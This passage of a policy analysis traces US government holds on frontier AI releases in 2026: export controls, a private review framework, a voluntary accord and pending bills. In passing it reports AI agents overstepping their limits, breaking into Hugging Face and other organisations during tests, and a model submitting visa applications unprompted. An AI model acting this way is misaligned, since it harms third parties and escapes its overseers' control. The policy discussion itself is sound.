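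Anthropic's customers were also worse off than OpenAI's. People who had started using Fable 5 on 10 June lost access on a Friday night, while OpenAI's customers kept the models they already had. If the government wants time to examine a model, asking before the launch does less damage.

### Whether either hold was for cyber readiness

The June directive at first took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it for defence, including some in countries allied to the United States. Axios says the loss "stunted" those countries' cyber capabilities. A hold designed to prepare defenders would instead give the model to software makers, utilities and hospitals, and would end when they had repaired enough. Lutnick let the approved American organisations resume using Mythos 5 after two weeks. On 30 June, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over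 access for its other partners, including those abroad.

The directive fits fear of foreign misuse much better than concern about flaws in the safeguards. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users, set the restrictions by nationality and ended them after assessing diversion. He did not ask how many flaws had been fixed. The choice of models also supports this explanation. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is a reason to withdraw Fable 5, but it has little bearing on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners. Including Mythos 5 makes sense if officials were also uneasy about foreign organisations having a strong hacking model.

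An export control is still an odd response to a jailbreak. American criminals could have used the same technique, and the directive did not restrict them. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. Officials may have expected and wanted that result, in which case they used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product in the United States.

GPT-5.6 comes closer to a readiness hold, because about 20 partners could use a strong hacking model for 13 days before attackers could. That gave those partners some help, but Anthropic allows maintainers 135 days before it publishes a flaw, roughly ten times as long. No one made the public launch depend on repairs. Commerce cleared the models after its testers had finished, so the hold mainly gave the government time to evaluate them.

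### Whether the government was right to act

The best argument for the directive starts from the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Only safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic itself called unmatched hacking ability, and a respected company had just found a flaw in them. On 12 June, officials could not know how much further the flaw extended. Sacks said they had asked Anthropic to act, without success. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Waiting for a court or a formal rule would have left the model on sale for months. The directive worked within hours, and the government lifted it once Anthropic had made a repair.

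Anthropic responded that it had tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result. If so, Fable 5 did nothing in the report that anyone couldn't already do with another model on the market, and withdrawing it did not keep those capabilities from a foreign intelligence service. The company argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

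Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a great deal of money at stake. But the claim is easy to check because the other models are public, and Lutnick lifted the controls without disputing the claim. The outcome also fits Anthropic's account better than Sacks's, because a company that had released something close to a cyber weapon would probably have needed more than a classifier and two and a half weeks to get it back on sale.

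That doesn't settle whether the decision was reasonable when Lutnick made it. With an uncertain report and a model this capable, it would have been easy to defend a pause of a few days to run the comparison, which looks like enough time. Keeping Fable 5 offline for two more weeks without publishing a reason is harder to defend.

Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Outsiders would need to check a scale written by the companies it applies to before officials relied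 on it, but even a rough scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about in June.

### The argument that this was licensing

Transformer concluded after the directive that "you need the government’s permission to release a frontier AI model". The Center for American Progress argued the same about the arrangements as a whole, and Dean Ball had already said the June order laid the groundwork for licensing. Much evidence supports these views. Lutnick's letter explicitly demanded a licence. Government officials then decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI waited for Commerce to clear GPT-5.6 before selling it. After June, any developer with a model that was strong at hacking would be foolish to launch it without asking the government first.

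Trump's order had disclaimed mandatory licensing only for its own section on testing, so a directive under export law did not formally contradict it. But the directive defeated much of the order's purpose. A supporter of AI oversight complained in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration had bypassed its own voluntary framework and used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

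Defenders can reply that holds on two companies don't amount to a regime. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Mayer Brown sees the directive as officials using the tools they had in an urgent case, and they could still write a better rule. The bureau could, for example, add models above a stated level of ability to the control list's holding category for newly identified technologies, so that every developer could see the threshold. But such a control would apply to exports, and a company that could verify its customers' nationality could still sell to Americans.

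The reply about numbers had weakened by 26 June, when OpenAI became the second company to wait. The word "licensing" is also misleading because it implies features the system lacked. The Food and Drug Administration tells a drug company what evidence to submit. In June 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could look up what would satisfy the government or how long it might take, and neither could appeal except by filing a lawsuit. Gold (2026) observes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the episode underlined the lack of any consistent framework.

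The companies accepted some government involvement. In its protest on 12 June, Anthropic objected to the process but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Such a statute would have made holds mandatory, but it would also have given the company more protection than the voluntary system did.

### The Pentagon dispute and the fear of retaliation

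Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk when Lutnick's letter arrived. Defense Secretary Hegseth responded to the directive by writing that "every passing day proves" he had been right to throw the company out. Some people therefore suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use.

The suspicion persists for several reasons. The government used its harshest tool against Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute, but only made a request to OpenAI. It gave no reasons, skipped a formal review by other agencies and reportedly planned not to restrict comparable models. Anthropic was also unusually vulnerable because it had announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors had valued it at $965 billion.

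The other evidence points to a less sinister explanation. The complaint began with Amazon, which loses money when Anthropic does. Lutnick signed the letter, and his department handled the talks that ended the controls while the Pentagon lawsuit continued. OpenAI, which had no such dispute, faced restrictions within two weeks. Anthropic's harsher treatment also has an ordinary cause, since Fable 5 was already on sale and, if Sacks is right, officials had tried asking first.

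Retaliation isn't needed to explain what happened, although bad relations may have made both sides quicker to assume the worst. Nobody can rule out retaliation while the government's reasons stay private, and the next company to negotiate a release will know that its other disputes with Washington might count against it. Published criteria would reduce that worry even if officials had acted in good faith all along.

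### Whether Chinese companies gained

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, says the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans "while Chinese competitors gain ground". There is little evidence of that gain. The clearest sign so far is that Zhipu marketed GLM-5.2 on "supply certainty", which is not evidence of sales.

The immediate gain was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have built anything important around it. They could still use Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and every other American model, and 18 days is a small fraction of China's lag by any independent estimate.

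A better test would compare how much foreign companies used Chinese models before and after 12 June. But GLM-5.2 came out in the same days, so any rise in its use might simply reflect its quality and low price. Interviews with European or Indian buyers about why they changed supplier would be more informative. Any damage may also show up late, if buyers choose a Chinese or European supplier a year later because of what happened in June.

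Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can contain frontier AI. They would prefer domestic rules, and cite China and European states as places that regulate AI without stifling competition. Anthropic's tests give their doubt some support, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government cannot shut off, did everything that Amazon's report had shown Fable 5 doing.

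## The unpublished framework and the White House accord, August to December 2026

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework Trump had ordered in June, under which developers can let the government examine a frontier model before release. The White House kept the framework private, though developers had good reason to want to read it after the improvised holds of June and July. Over the next two months Trump set up an AI task force and got six companies to sign a safety accord, while OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release.

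### What the framework covers

A White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. But Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the companies were reviewing a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the text was final. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that no participant has publicly described a final agreement.

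Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. They said that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. Nolan's source added that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

This is not quite the test in the June order, which relied on a classified measure of hacking ability. Officials may intend to use that measure to judge national security risk, or they may also want to cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The phrase "state-of-the-art" could also leave a gap, because the frontier advances with each new model. A smaller company could release a model as good at hacking as Mythos a year later and fall outside the framework, whereas a fixed threshold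 for hacking ability would cover every model that reached it. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

During a review, officials would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" but doesn't specify whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, a review would slow development as well as sales, because companies use unreleased models to help build the next ones. The limit seems more likely to apply to government employees, since the June order asked for protections against insider risk whenever the government handles a company's model.

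OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had given the White House joint comments on a draft. According to Politico reporting cited by Campus Technology, they asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House accepted. In these tests a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results, so some customers might be using a version of a model that the government was still examining.

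Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more useful, because testers see roughly what the public will get, but it also makes a delay more likely. Suppose a company has a rough version ready on 1 September and plans to launch on 1 October. If the government could start with the rough version, its 30 days would end on launch day. If the company waits until 25 September to submit a nearly finished model, and the government takes the full 30 days, the launch slips to 25 October.

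### Who can read the rules

Trump's order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." Companies that officials didn't invite to the meetings had to guess what was in the framework.

There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret, because detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, according to Campus Technology. But this doesn't justify hiding who makes the decisions, how long they may take or how a developer can object. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, that would tell developers whether to expect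 a review. That would also address Ball's complaint about laboratory staff without security clearances.

Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, asked for a public framework in a letter of 3 August. They wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would be involved, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

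In October Conner was still asking in Lawfare who had access to the framework, which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because Britain's AISI tests American models before release, and its results are one of the few outside checks on what companies claim. In September AISI reported its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This is some evidence that the framework does not forbid such sharing, though the tests may have relied on an arrangement that predates the framework.

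Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

Legally, the framework creates a voluntary window rather than a mandated hold, because the government has not published it and no developer has to take part. Campus Technology lists ways Washington could still press a company to join, including federal contracts, research funding, export controls and access to classified work. After the directive against Anthropic, any developer would have found the mention of export controls hard to ignore.

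### What the exclusion of open models means for China

Axios reports that the framework excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. It therefore does not cover the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that Nolan says "keep landing uncomfortably close to the American frontier".

The exclusion changes little for the Chinese companies. The US government can't compel a developer in Hangzhou to submit a model, and DeepSeek would have no reason to share its weights with American intelligence officials. Government testers can still download a Chinese model after its release, as they did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

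The exclusion matters more for American companies that publish weights. Review before release would be most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights once they are out, but the framework applies it only to closed ones. The White House has not publicly explained this choice, which fits the AI Action Plan's support for American open models.

People who work with open models disagree about whether they have gained. Some told Nolan that companies trying to catch up would face fewer hurdles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Both could happen, since a bank may well pay more for a model the NSA has examined, while a start-up will probably care more about price.

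The exclusion creates the imbalance that opponents of holds had warned about, since a closed American model might wait 30 days and a Chinese open one would not wait. But the open models' lag in hacking ability is much longer than 30 days. The senators raise a better objection in their letter, that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and foreign governments towards Chinese alternatives. Publishing the framework would partly answer this objection by making waits predictable.

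### Who decided the timing of later launches

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. Early access doesn't by itself delay a launch, so the disclosure shows only that the practice was spreading beyond Anthropic and OpenAI.

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test after the framework. On 7 August OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days. It limited the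 full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The available evidence suggests, though not strongly, that the caution over Astra was OpenAI's own decision. OpenAI gave its own reasons for it. The company had openly blamed the government for the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June, when Altman began his announcement with the words "Bad news", and he would have had the same reason to complain if officials had also held up Astra. A government review could still have taken place at the same time, since the 27 days between OpenAI's warning and the first release nearly fit the government's 30-day window, but the secrecy of the process would make that hard to confirm.

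In late September OpenAI itself decided to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's safety concerns. Meta had also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

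Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Google's chief executive had signed the White House accord the day before, but companies plan launches more than a day ahead, and restricted starts were already normal for strong models. Without a statement from Google or the government, there is no good reason to credit officials with the restriction.

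OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it worried about what the model would do without being asked, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos under Project Glasswing because customers might misuse it. OpenAI's worry came from experience, as its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability in July. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached other organisations on three occasions, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

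A release hold would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in involved an unreleased model still held by OpenAI. Holding a model back gives defenders time only if the developer can contain it. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for governing AI often ignored companies' internal use of their models. The framework covers how the government must guard a submitted model, but there is no report of a matching duty for its developer.

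### Calls for a slower pace and Trump's response

In June, Anthropic had proposed a global agreement on how to slow AI development if necessary, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Cilluffo's *Closing the frontier AI gap*. The company worried about the point at which AI could build its own successors, which it said "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

The calls grew louder after the summer's break-ins. On 9 September OpenAI asked for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark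 Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Trump refused, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the president continued to oppose federal legislation. Even Amodei told reporters at the White House that day that the aim was to "win (the AI race) and win safely".

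Industry opposition was a good explanation for the failure of release bars in the states in 2024 and 2025. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a federally mandated hold in September 2026, when two of the three leading developers were asking for binding rules and the president was refusing them. Those calls don't show that the companies would have accepted a mandated hold, though. Neither had asked for a fixed waiting period on every release, and it is easier to call for regulation when the president is certain to refuse it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that pledges could not substitute for legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' race.

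### The accord of 29 September

After a meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which Duball reports is formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. They also promised to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. They agreed to accept outside assessment and to have an independent board committee review reports on these controls.

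The administration announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said that models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused them. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start".

On 3 December the task force and the companies set dates for parts of the accord. CNA (2026) carried the White House's account:

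| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

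Oddly, the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for the standards the auditor is to check. Board committees are due to meet by the day the standards are due, so their first reviews may have little to examine. Although the accord sets deadlines, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls it "nonbinding".

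None of the commitments refers to a release date. An auditor's bad report could lead a board to postpone a launch, but the board would be free to ignore it, and the accord gives the government no right to insist on a delay. The accord's controls are meant to stop a model from breaking into systems by itself, which is a different danger from the one the June order addresses. A model that does exactly what its user asks could pass every check and still help a criminal attack a hospital, so even full compliance would do little for cyber readiness.

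### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks. Trump gave them 120 days, until February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

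Within days, the Force took its first action, telling AI companies to disclose any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

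The instruction could delay a release indirectly, because a developer that must immediately fix misbehavior found in testing may have to retrain the model or add safeguards before launch. OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a problem of this kind without being told to. But the instruction applies after an incident, so it would not delay a model that behaved well but was very good at hacking.

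At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and commissioned a risk assessment from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The assessment will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. A recommendation for holds would belong under cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Sacks, who opposed the May draft of the June order, sits on both the council and the Force, so a proposal for compulsory delays would face a sceptic in both bodies.

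### The government's testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, spent most of 2026 without stable leadership. Officials hired a director in April but fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute then ran it as acting director. AP's November report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

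By the autumn CAISI had been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the new name doesn't necessarily mean that the office tests a different kind of system. The change in who its staff report to is more important. Two former officials told AP that the White House had informally asked staff to report to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

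The office had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outsiders could judge published work such as the spring report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the change weakens a useful check. If the government now approves or delays a model based on unpublished tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision followed from the results.

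Some people argue that being closer to the president under the new arrangement could bring the office more money and attention, both of which it needs. A recommendation to delay a model would also carry more weight coming from the White House. Critics told AP that officials might soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Both effects are possible, and in either case the office has no power of its own to stop a release.

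The testers also face a technical problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking is correct would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Such a test could also miss the behaviour that worried OpenAI, since a model may finish its assigned task and still have gone somewhere without permission.

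### The dialogue with China

On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

As announced, neither part could delay a release. The channel is for use after something has gone wrong, and the dialogue committed neither country to hold anything back. The dialogue could matter later, because the strongest argument against American holds is that China would not wait. That argument would be much weaker if both countries agreed to withhold models above some level of hacking ability. They would need a way to verify compliance, and tests on private models are hard to inspect from abroad. Amodei's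 third step, cooperation between countries, depends on solving the same problem.

### Bills that could delay a release

Congress had several proposals before it by the end of the year. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI and make decisions that people can see and question. Her proposal would take this work away from the intelligence agencies, which Trump put in charge of it in June. The Center for American Progress calls the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address some of the problems that the summer's holds exposed. Tech Policy Press describes the AI Incident Reporting Act and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies on transparency, independent audits and security tests.

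| Proposal | Main measure | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Licences for AI laboratories | Yes, if the department refused or delayed a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, one model at a time |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge can block a dangerous model at the government's request | Yes, if the judge agreed |
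| AI Kill Switch Act | By its title, a power to shut a model down | More likely to withdraw a model than to delay one |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Audits and security tests of frontier systems | Only if a company had to finish or pass the tests before launch |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce must tell congressional leaders and committees about reports of serious incidents | No |

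Only the Ban Superintelligence Act would clearly make every developer wait for permission. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would keep decisions case by case, as in June, but would base them on a statute. Conner argues that any such power should be temporary, and that Congress should require the government to disclose its use, let companies challenge it in court, and keep its own right to override it.

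House Speaker Mike Johnson gave little sign in September that a bill would pass soon. He said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force, and called consensus "elusive". Such rapid change makes it difficult to legislate a bar on release, because a statute has to define which models it covers. But Congress could write the power to suspend a model into law and leave the technical definition to an agency that can revise it, as it does with drugs.
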